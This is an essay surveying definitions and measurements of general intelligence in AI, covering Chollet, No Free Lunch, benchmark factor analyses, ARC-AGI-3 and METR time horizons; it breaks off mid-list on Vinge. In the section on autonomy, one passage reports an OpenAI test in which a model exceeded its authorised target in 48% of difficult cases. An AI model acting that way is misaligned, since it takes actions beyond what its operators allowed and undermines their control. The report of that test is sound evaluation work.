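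Two hypothetical programs each win 70% of their games against the same bridge club. Program A's developers gave it an expert's bidding system and ten million practice deals. Program B began with the rules and learned from 500 deals. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition B is far more intelligent. If the club adopts a new scoring rule, B should need much less practice than A to get back to 70%.

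Chollet uses a fraction called generalisation difficulty to measure how far the new cases differ from the practice cases:

$$GD = \frac{H(\text{Sol} \mid \text{TrainSol})}{H(\text{Sol})}$$

Sol is the shortest program that does well enough on the new cases, and TrainSol is the shortest one that does as well as possible on the practice cases. The difficulty is a fraction. Its numerator is the amount of extra program needed to get Sol from TrainSol, and its denominator is roughly the length of Sol. If Sol is 1,000 bits long and getting it from TrainSol takes 250 more bits, the difficulty is 0.25. If TrainSol already handles the new cases, the difficulty is 0, and success on them is no evidence of an ability to generalise.

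Chollet also distinguishes a learning system from the program it produces. For a game-playing network, the training procedure is the intelligent system, and the finished network is a "skill program", a fixed record of what the procedure has learned. On this view, the copy of KataGo that people download has only skill, and any intelligence belongs to the procedure that trained it.

Legg and Hutter disagree with Chollet about efficiency less than it seems. They don't count computing power, since nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. But their formula does favour agents that learn quickly from experience, because slow learners miss rewards. They disagree with Chollet more deeply about range, because they want one scale for every possible agent, while Chollet thinks a measure needs a chosen range of tasks and that the human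 range is the only one we currently know how to assess.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, treats efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but expresses doubt that it is all people mean by the word. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only true one either. Forecasters should also be cautious about relying on it, because an inefficient learner could still transform an economy if someone could afford to train it. Programs A and B win equally often, so an employer who could buy either wouldn't care how many practice deals A needed.

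### Is generality all or nothing?

Chollet writes that general intelligence is a spectrum and "not a binary property". The "Levels of AGI" framework, by Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades performance from "emerging" upwards but divides breadth into only two categories, narrow and general. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, reports that the framework placed the leading language models at "Emerging AGI", with no deployed system at "Competent AGI". Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, writes that it classed current systems as competent narrow AI that had not reached any level of AGI. If two readers can disagree about whether the framework counts the same systems as narrow or general, the division probably doesn't mark a difference in kind. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel avoid this problem by grading generality itself, as one of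 several dimensions on which AI agents differ.

Any sharp line between narrow and general AI is also sensitive to the choice of tasks. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that calling a system general is meaningful only if we specify the tasks, how often each comes up, how they are scored and what resources the system may use. He proves that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can make a system no longer count as AGI.

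This is less alarming than it sounds, because any pass mark has the same effect. Suppose AGI means succeeding at 90% of tasks, and a system succeeds at 90.1%. If an examiner replaces 0.2% of the tasks, all of which the system passes, with tasks it fails, its score drops to 89.9% and it no longer counts as AGI, though its abilities haven't changed. Majumdar's proof is a good reason to report a graded score along with the tasks used to measure it.

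In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring only generality instead of intelligence, which they regard as an unproven hidden property. They define generality as average performance over a range of tasks. They add that an average can mislead because it doesn't show whether a system fails only the hardest tasks or fails easy ones. To capture this difference, they use $1/S$, where $S$ is how widely a system's successes spread along a scale of difficulty.

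On its own, this second measure gives a strange result. By their formula, a system that solves every task up to difficulty 10 and none beyond has an $S$ of about 9. One that solves every task up to difficulty 100 has an $S$ of about 289, so it scores much lower for generality. $1/S$ seems to measure how predictable a system's failures are, which is worth knowing but different from breadth.

Bakshi, a lawyer, argues that general intelligence differs in kind from narrow skill. Bakshi draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics to list 23 requirements for general intelligence, such as a connection between words and the things they stand for. Bakshi holds that none of these reduces to another, so neither a single breakthrough nor ever-larger models could supply them all. That conclusion doesn't follow, because one training method might produce several abilities even if no one could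 explain any of them in terms of the others. Similarly, nobody can reduce the idea of money to physics, yet a mint makes money by physical means. Bakshi does offer five predictions that benchmarks could prove wrong, which is more than most people who hold this view have done.

### Are people general?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people don't have general intelligence either. One of the colleagues, the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, had already made this case in public. They say that evolution fitted people for the tasks they needed to survive, and that people feel general only because they can't see their blind spots. They even say that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, isn't good at chess, since it is now fairly easy to write a program that plays much better.

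Chollet, who also considers human intelligence specialised, gives examples of its limits. People are nearly perfect at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. They are good at packing flat shapes together, much worse at packing shapes in three dimensions, and unable to do it in four.

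Carlsen's losses to computers are weaker evidence, because they concern how well he plays, while generality concerns how many different things someone can learn. Legg and Hutter use chess to make the opposite point, arguing that if the rules changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it. Chess is also far too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for it, so strong human players show that people can learn things they didn't evolve to do.

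In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis took universal intelligence to mean acting well in every computable environment. He considered the brain general in a weaker sense, because like a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory) it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people can do neither, because real brains have limited time, memory and attention.

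The words "given enough" make Hassabis's version very easy to satisfy, because with unlimited memory and an example of every case, even Block's lookup table could "learn" any finite task. No one could meet the standard of acting well in every computable environment. People differ from KataGo in how much they can learn with the time and memory they really have, which neither standard measures.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

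Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Suppose two search methods, $a_1$ and $a_2$, each try $m$ options on a problem $f$, without trying any option twice, and let $d$ be a list of results they might get. Then

$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_2)$$

Averaged over every possible problem, the two methods are equally likely to produce any given list of results. If one method does better on some problems, it must do worse on the rest by the same total amount.

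A similar result holds for learning from examples. Suppose a row of five lights can show any of 32 patterns of on and off, all equally likely. If the first four lights are on, the fifth will still be on only half the time, so predicting that the run will continue works no better than predicting that it will break.

The No Free Lunch theorem is a good argument against the possibility of a learner that beats its rivals on every possible problem. Majumdar uses No Free Lunch results this way, against the definition of AGI as the capacity to learn any task from data. But the theorem has much less bearing on the problems people face, because it weights every possible problem equally, and nearly all possible problems have no pattern.

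A task that consists of answering yes or no to each of $2^{20}$ inputs (about a million) can be defined in $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ ways, one for every possible list of answers. Fewer than $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ of these tasks have a program shorter than a million bits, so less than one in $2^{48{,}000}$ has a description even 5% shorter than the list itself. For the others there is nothing to learn, so the best anyone can do is memorise the answers.

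In medicine, grammar and engineering, the same causes tend to have the same effects from one day to the next, and nearby things tend to resemble each other. A method that expects such regularities can therefore beat one that doesn't across a huge range of real problems. Chollet similarly says that the laws of physics make our universe a specialised environment, so treating all possible problems as equally likely doesn't fit it. Legg and Hutter's measure also gives more weight to environments with patterns, which is why a learner can outscore an agent that acts at random.

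So the theorem supports only the conclusion that every learner's success depends on assumptions that suit its world. Those assumptions may still be broad, since the ones that help with chemistry may also help with cooking and carpentry.

Goldfeder and colleagues make a more practical argument for specialists: limited resources achieve more on one task than when spread across many. They concede that training on related tasks together can help. They propose replacing the idea of AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that could learn to beat people at anything people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. This is more demanding than most definitions of AGI. They say it is closest to Chollet's definition, but they object to calling it general, so much of their dispute with Hassabis is about whether to use the word "general".

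### The general factor in AI systems

Psychologists have studied general intelligence statistically and found that a single general factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores on mental tests. Some researchers have looked for a similar factor in AI, with language models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests.

As Krakauer recounts, Ilić and Gignac found in 2024 that one factor accounted for about 66% of the variance in the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks. They preferred the term "achievement" to "intelligence" for what they had measured, because it resembled acquired knowledge more than an ability to handle new problems.

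Krakauer himself collected scores for 39 models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 benchmarks. More than half the possible scores are missing, and only 19 models had results on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. On these five, one factor accounted for 90% of the variance. He then divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis without the science benchmark:

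| Period | Models | Share of variance on one factor |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that the factor was strongest while every laboratory was building models the same way, by making them larger and training them on more text. He thinks it weakened as the laboratories began to specialise and as reasoning models arrived. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer.

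A general factor can appear without any general ability behind it. If models from 2020, 2022 and 2024 scored 20, 50 and 80 on arithmetic and 30, 60 and 90 on law, the scores would correlate perfectly, even if the developers had improved the two skills by entirely separate methods. When Krakauer subtracted a steady trend over time from each benchmark, the factor's share on the five core benchmarks fell from 90% to 77%. So progress over time explains some of the factor but not most of it. Subtracting the trend doesn't remove every other source of correlation, though. At any given date, a rich laboratory may be ahead on every benchmark because it can afford more computing power.

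Shared training data is harder to rule out. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and a model that has learned from more of it will know more about both law and chemistry. Its scores in the two subjects then rise together even if nothing inside the model connects them. Developers also work to improve their models' scores on popular benchmarks.

The fall to 64% is much too weak to support an argument because it comes from only four models, which Krakauer says is too few for a statistical test. He randomly shuffled the scores of the seven models from mid-2024, repeating this 10,000 times, and in one shuffle out of twenty the largest factor accounted for at least 64% of the variance. With only four models, this would happen by chance more often. Scores on several benchmarks were also close to the maximum by then, and when every model scores above 90%, the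 remaining differences may be mostly noise.

His better evidence is a fall from 92% to 77% on the five core benchmarks between the two middle periods, though seven models per period is still very few. He found no statistical support for a second factor in any group large enough to test.

Krakauer also reports that after he subtracts the general factor, most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks are negative. He takes this as a sign that models gain at one kind of task partly at the expense of another. But the subtraction itself produces this pattern, because a model that scores above its overall level on one test has to score below it on others. With five tests that count about equally, the average correlation should be near −0.25, and he found −0.24. The clusters he describes, mathematics with science and arithmetic with coding, may still be real.

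Even a large and well-established factor wouldn't show that general intelligence is a distinct thing. Chollet compares it to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb well, so a range of sports tests would yield a fitness factor. But fitness doesn't come from any single part of the body, and even the fittest athlete couldn't survive on Venus. The factor also describes how scores vary across a group of models, so it doesn't measure how general any one model is. If every model gained 20 points on every test, the factor wouldn't change.

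### What a difference in kind would look like

The clearest case of a difference in kind would be a component that general systems have and narrow ones lack, and whose removal would destroy a system's breadth but leave its separate skills intact. None of these studies has found one. KataGo, AlphaFold and large language models are all neural networks whose weights a training program adjusts little by little. Language models differ from the other two largely in the breadth of what they learn from. Reasoning models looked like the best candidate for something new in Krakauer's data, but he had too few of them to tell.

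Generality might instead begin at a threshold, with breadth increasing slowly as developers add data and computing power, and then jumping. Researchers would need to show that the jump still appears under a different scoring rule, because a strict pass mark can make steady improvement look sudden. Computing does have one threshold of this kind, since a machine either can run any program, given enough memory, or it can't. Ordinary home computers crossed that threshold decades ago without becoming intelligent, so Hassabis's comparison with a Turing machine doesn't identify what is special about people.

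Open-ended learning is the most plausible candidate for a difference in kind. A system would have it if it kept gaining skills that its makers hadn't planned for, used each one to learn the next, and showed no sign of levelling off. Humanity as a whole has arguably done this for thousands of years, using writing, schools and instruments to make up for the limits of individual brains. Chollet grants that collaboration and tools widen people's range, but he calls the gain incremental and short of universality. Majumdar argues that no system with finite resources can carry its learning over to new tasks without limit. "Open-ended" can therefore mean only that nobody has found the limit yet, which is hard to distinguish from a very large amount of ordinary learning ability.

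A fair test would have a system learn a long series of unfamiliar subjects, without retraining by its developers, and record whether each took less experience to learn than the one before. None of these studies reports such a result for any machine. For now the evidence favours a difference of degree, though possibly a very large one.

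## Are today's AI systems still narrow?

If narrow and general systems differ only in degree, a system could stop being narrow without any single breakthrough. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, four academics at the University of California San Diego (Chen, Belkin and colleagues) argue that by reasonable standards the best large language models already have general intelligence.

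Today's language models clearly aren't narrow. A model that drafts contracts, debugs code and explains thermodynamics does much more than one task or a few related ones. Even the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word, is narrow only in form, because predicting the next word of a chemistry paper takes some knowledge of chemistry. It is harder to say whether a system that isn't narrow is therefore general.

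### The claim and its evidence

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Johnson, writing about their argument for the university, explains that they require both breadth (ability in several fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in each). They don't require perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like way of thinking or abilities beyond any person's. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they also admit that no sharp line marks where general intelligence begins. Some cases are still clear, since humans have it and a pocket calculator doesn't.

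They sort the evidence into three tiers:

- The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. In March 2025 other researchers at San Diego found that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the real humans.
- The expert tier covers gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
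- The superhuman tier covers revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They say the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that few humans ever reach the third.

They argue from these results to intelligence by inference to the best explanation. Like Turing, they think we should judge machines as we judge other people, inferring intelligence from what others say and the problems they solve. No single test is decisive, but the evidence builds up, and they add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

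### Has AGI changed its meaning?

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus reject the definition. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they say that AGI originally meant competence that stays robust and flexible in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and colleagues have weakened it to mean good scores on particular tests.

The history of the term only partly supports the critics. Gubrud and Goertzel did have broad, adaptable competence in mind when they used it. But the critics also cite Legg and Hutter, whose definition is entirely about behaviour, and then reject such definitions later in the same essay. The history is therefore a good reason to demand harder and less familiar tests, but not to examine how a system works internally.

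Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, complains that Chen and colleagues shift their definition of general intelligence during their argument. They define it by what humans can do, but when critics say that some human tasks need a body, they dismiss that requirement as anthropocentric. The complaint is fair, but Chen and colleagues could fix the definition by stating that "cognitive" tasks don't include controlling a body.

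*Turing cycles* (2026) objects to their shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which makes people think of superintelligence and science-fiction robots. It also describes human-level intelligence as a mix of related abilities, so today's systems may have it in one sense but not in another.

### Does good performance show intelligence?

Marcus and his co-authors also argue against inferring general ability from test performance. Companies have strong reasons to train their systems for well-known benchmarks, sometimes on the questions themselves, and a system that scores well may not perform as well in even a slightly different situation. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026, Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives the example of GPT-4. It did exceptionally well on programming problems that had appeared before its training stopped in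 2021 and much worse on later ones, probably because it had seen the earlier problems.

Marcus and his co-authors describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident verdicts even when the evidence was described as uncertain in the input. This is good evidence that two processes can agree on easy cases and still differ on hard ones. It is weaker evidence that the models lack intelligence, since many intelligent people are overconfident.

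They also mention that psychologists in the 1960s trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons succeeded with pictures they had never seen, but this didn't show that they could reason flexibly about people. The comparison would be more convincing if language models had one such skill, as the pigeons did, instead of thousands.

Part of their evidence is an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. A general system could also have a small effect over that period if it spread slowly, so the estimate doesn't establish that today's systems are narrow.

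*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because engineers would have to model systems that mathematics can't adequately model. It adds that recent audits of benchmarks undermine the evidence from rising scores. But flawed benchmarks are a reason to build better ones, and the mathematical argument seems to rule out systems that already exist. Nobody had an adequate mathematical model of conversation, yet developers trained systems to converse by giving them examples. Bakshi objects more modestly that existing benchmarks test only part of what general intelligence requires, so better scores can't show that a system has the rest.

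### Does it matter where a machine came from?

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and language models as comparable black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind works, so intelligence is the only explanation we have for what people do. But engineers know that the language models they built work by statistically predicting text, and Vannacci thinks this principle is enough to explain the models' behaviour. He says that establishing AGI would require evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for what it does.

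No machine could meet this condition, since everything a machine does comes from its mechanism. The same is presumably true of brains, yet if neuroscientists fully explained how neurons produce thought, nobody would conclude that people weren't intelligent. Vannacci could answer that people qualify regardless, because the concept of intelligence comes from them, but then he would be excluding machines by definition. "It predicts text" also describes what developers trained a model to do, but doesn't explain how the trained network does it. Similarly, knowing that natural selection favoured genes that spread doesn't explain how people do algebra.

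The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better argument from origins in his comment on Daily Nous. He accepts that we infer intelligence from behaviour, but says the inference should use everything we know. A glance is usually enough to recognise fruit in a grocery shop, but not if the shopper knows that people have spent years making convincing imitations and that some might be on the shelves. Similarly, we know that someone who answers well without a phone has used a human brain, and that a language model never grew up or went to school. The same answer can therefore be good evidence of intelligence in a person and poor evidence in a machine, without our being prejudiced.

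Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, makes the point clearer. A test result multiplies the odds that a model has general ability, as opposed to a knack for imitation, by

$$\frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{general ability})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{imitation})}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with general ability would pass a law exam 90% of the time, and a model that had only absorbed thousands of past papers would pass 80% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds that a model has general ability by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, which is hardly any evidence. If the test is a game unlike anything in the training data, and the chances of success are 60% and 2%, success multiplies the odds by 30. If we know how a model was trained, we can judge which tests to trust, and enough good tests could outweigh low initial odds.

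Maudlin wouldn't accept that last step. When another commenter asked whether any performance could persuade him by itself, he said no, because a lookup table could produce the same output. But we know that language models are far too small to contain such a table, and on his own principle we should use that knowledge too. He replies that language models prove that an unintelligent system can be smaller than the universe, but he is assuming that they are unintelligent.

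A more technical version of the suspicion is that language models only interpolate, or fill in the space between their training examples. In a discussion on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, one contributor objected that interpolation is hard even to define, because in data with very many dimensions nearly every new input lies outside the range of earlier examples. Another agreed that the models only interpolate but thought that most human work, including most science, is interpolation too.

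### Autonomy, bodies and slow learning

Chen and colleagues accept that current models don't form their own goals or start anything unprompted, and that even coding agents usually wait for a request. They compare the models to the oracle at Delphi and argue that a source that answered every question accurately would be intelligent even if it never spoke first. Will Conner replies on Daily Nous that general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals when circumstances change, which an oracle never has to do.

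The oracle works well for someone who only wants questions answered, but less well for someone who wants to hand over a year-long project, where much of the work is deciding what to do next. An agent that waits for a request may also still not keep to it. OpenAI tested whether its models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did, though this is one company's test of its own products.

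Chen and colleagues argue that intelligence does not require a body. They say that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Hawking is a poor example because, as Conner points out, he had a body. People who think bodies matter usually mean that a creature becomes intelligent by acting and responding to what happens. AI agents can now do some of this in software and games, so their lack of a body is a weaker objection than it was when chatbots could only talk.

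The third answer concerns learning. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that a model receives ten thousand to a hundred thousand times as much language as a child. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays just as well as one who took a year. This is true of chess, but it doesn't answer Chollet, who would ask how quickly each could learn another game. Frank suggests that part of the gap may exist because children are born with some concepts, learn through several senses and learn from other people.

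### Jagged abilities

Many critics now accept that the models are broad but point to gaps in their abilities. Mitchell calls their intelligence jagged because they do very well on some problems and fail on others that look much the same to a person. Her example comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, though five of Sunday's were smaller than average. The size of the kiwis doesn't matter, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. All the models the researchers tested in 2025 did substantially worse on problems with such details added.

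Jaggedness is a different fault from narrowness. KataGo is good at one thing, while a language model is good at many things but has gaps. These gaps make it harder to know when to rely on the model. If a new colleague can solve differential equations, nobody needs to check her long division, but a language model that can solve them might still need its long division checked. A general factor doesn't remove this problem, because we can't use it to predict which sum a given model will get wrong.

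Newer models have since replaced the ones Apple tested, so the size of the effect may have changed. Mitchell's warning about human tests is less likely to become outdated. People who set a bar exam assume that the candidate hasn't memorised much of the internet, but a language model may have done something close to that. Passing the exam may therefore not predict the same things about a model as about a person.

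### A score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to measure the full range of an AI system's cognitive abilities. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took the abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on mental tests. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, adapted human tests for each and gave each ability 10% of the total score. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

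| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 improved most in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. It did not improve at storing long-term memories, which means retaining new information from recent experience, such as a user's corrections or the plot of a story. It also did not improve at retrieval, which includes not making things up.

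The total depends on decisions that psychology doesn't settle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists several, including how to adapt human tests to machines, how to weight the abilities and how to combine them. Without vision, hearing and speed, GPT-5 would get 44 points out of 70, or 63%. If the ten scores were multiplied, on the grounds that a mind needs all ten abilities, both models would get zero. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) adds that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities that were on the list they started from. They did so because they wanted to assess the mind and not its sensors or limbs.

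A low total doesn't prove that a system lacks general intelligence. David Duffy, another commenter on Daily Nous, compares language models to people with neurological conditions, such as patients with Korsakoff's syndrome who can't remember earlier conversations. He says such patients can still be generally intelligent. That seems right, but a patient who can't form lasting memories would struggle to learn a new profession. The zero may therefore be a better guide than the total to what a system can do at work.

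The scores are getting old. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and we can infer little from its reasoning score of 7 about how well its successors handle unfamiliar problems.

### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark from ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, and it resembles the unfamiliar game in the Bayesian example. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) explains that an agent has to explore unfamiliar games, work out their rules and goals, and plan its moves, all without instructions. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best score for a leading model was about 0.5%. Two later models did no better, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

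In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the program that shows the game to the model, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

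OpenAI had complained about this before Astra came out. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company said that retaining GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and shortening its conversations tripled its scores. Sol then finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

The harness mattered more than how long Astra reasoned. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter runs were also cheaper, at about $19,000 for the best score against $26,000 in the Standard harness. TNW also corrected its earlier coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a score from the Standard harness.

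The right comparison between models is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a huge gain. The 99.9% score better reflects what Astra can do with its usual memory aids. Letting it keep its reasoning between moves is fair, and the adapter's two functions are useful for many tasks besides these games. But the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% shows how much Astra depends on software to keep track of where it is in a task.

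ARC Prize also reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and developed its own shorthand to keep track of them. This is hard to explain as recitation, and it largely refutes the claim that language models can't handle unfamiliar problems at all.

The count of actions doesn't show that Astra learns as efficiently as a person in Chollet's sense, because it leaves out prior knowledge, and Astra's training included far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The games are also small and respond at once to every move, whereas a new manager may wait a year to find out whether a decision was a mistake.

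### Longer tasks and reliability

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, listed what most experts agreed general-purpose AI systems could and couldn't do. The systems could hold fluent conversations in many languages, write code for well-defined tasks and solve exam-style science problems at graduate level. They couldn't carry out projects lasting several days on their own, very reliably avoid false statements, control a robot to do useful housework, solve problems that need novel insight, or work as well in languages that are rare online as in English.

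The item about novel insight already looks out of date. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that mathematicians had worked on for decades. Marcus and his co-authors had played down earlier results of this kind, saying that the models mostly recombined known techniques and that some of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure. It is hard to call this conjecture obscure, though the proof may still rely on known techniques, as many human proofs do.

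For longer work, the best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, introduced in 2025. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and record which of them a model completes. They then fit a curve to the results, which one can write as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

Here $t$ is how long the task takes a person, $k$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and $k$ is 1. It would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. It would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person about 73 seconds or less.

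An agent can have a long horizon and still be unreliable, so someone who wants to leave it unsupervised should look at its horizon at higher success rates. These horizons are harder to measure, because a test needs hundreds of short tasks to tell 99% from 97%. The estimate also becomes guesswork once a model completes most of the longest tasks in the set, and long tasks are expensive to write and time. Tests work best when a program can check the answer, which favours coding over work such as negotiating a lease.

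Chen and colleagues defend models that state falsehoods by pointing out that people make mistakes too. But a commenter on Daily Nous noted that a philosophy professor can usually say which of her answers are shaky, while a language model's errors are much harder to predict. Such warnings let people work safely with fallible colleagues. A model that made more mistakes than the professor but flagged its shaky answers might be more useful than one that made fewer mistakes without warning.

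Open-ended judgement is the hardest ability to assess because nobody has an answer key. One contributor to Leiter Reports said that law professors had found language models deciding cases more like law students than like judges. He thought this was because the models learn from written opinions, while judges also act on reasons they don't write down. More written opinions wouldn't supply those reasons. Mitchell similarly argues that most jobs aren't collections of separate tasks, because someone has to see how the tasks affect one another and adapt when circumstances change. Benchmarks mostly measure tasks one at a time, so they leave this ability largely untested.

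### Who does the adapting?

The self-published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) proposes a different way to tell whether a system is narrow. Engineers choose many settings, called hyperparameters, that a system doesn't learn for itself, such as the size of its network and how fast it adjusts its weights. Kriuk calls a system more adaptive the fewer of these settings it needs from people while still doing well on a wide variety of tasks. Narrow systems need people to choose many settings, while a general system would need none and would also form its own goals.

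Kriuk grants that large models cover an enormous range of tasks, but says people still adapt them to each use by choosing prompts, reference documents and further training, so scale has "moved, not removed" the human. He adds that a large language model can't change its own structure, for example by becoming a decision tree when one would suit the problem better.

That last objection is much weaker now, because an agent with access to a computer can write and train a decision tree. Kriuk also underestimates how much moving the human changes. The engineers who built a chess program would have to start again for draughts, while a language model's developers do most of their tuning once, and a user can then get a new task done with a sentence of instructions, which a new employee would need too. But to make a model do well in a specialist field, a laboratory's staff often have to find or produce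 large amounts of data in that field, and in those cases Kriuk is right that people do the adapting.

Measuring how much human work each additional task takes would be more useful than counting hyperparameters. By that measure Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3, where nobody had to explain the games to it. It would probably do worse at a firm whose staff know the procedures but have never written them down. A person learns such procedures over months of ordinary work. A standard language model's weights don't change while people use it, so it loses what it learns in one session unless it, or other software, keeps a record for the next. Such records help, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show, but nobody has shown that they can replace months of practice.

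### Which definitions do today's systems meet?

| Definition | Do the leading systems meet it? |
|---|---|
| Narrow AI, built or trained for one task or a few related ones | No, they do far too many things |
| Baum's AGI, which reasons across a wide range of domains | Yes |
| The general intelligence of Chen and colleagues, able to do almost all human cognitive tasks | Yes by their account, but doubtful if judgement over long projects counts |
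| AGI as a system that can do, or learn to do, nearly all the cognitive tasks people can | Not clearly, since lasting learning on the job is still weak |
| The AGI of Hendrycks and colleagues, with full marks on ten abilities | No for GPT-5, at 57% |
| Wikipedia's AGI of 2016, able to do any intellectual task that a human can | No |
| Kriuk's adaptive system, which needs no settings from people | No |
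| The adaptable intelligence of Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, able to learn to beat people at anything people do | No |
| Strong AI in Searle's sense, a program that really is a mind | No, and on his argument no program could |

The table omits Legg and Hutter's measure and Chollet's because neither has a pass mark. The ability to do physical work affects only some of the answers. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition excludes motor skills, so a robot's inability to load a dishwasher doesn't count against it there, but it matters a great deal to someone who expects AI to take over most jobs. More of the answers depend on lasting memory. A model that could keep learning from its daily work would come closer to meeting several of these definitions, even if its exam results stayed the same.

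## Can people predict what a smarter system would do?

People who say that nobody could anticipate the effects of general AI are often thinking of systems that go beyond AGI and are smarter than anyone. An AGI that only matched people would be about as hard to predict as a person, apart from its speed and the number of copies someone could run. The main argument that smarter systems would be unpredictable comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer.

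### Vinge's argument

In a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Minds drive technological progress, and so far the best minds available have been human.
2. Technology will soon produce greater minds, through AI, through computer networks that "wake up", through close links between people and computers, or through biology.
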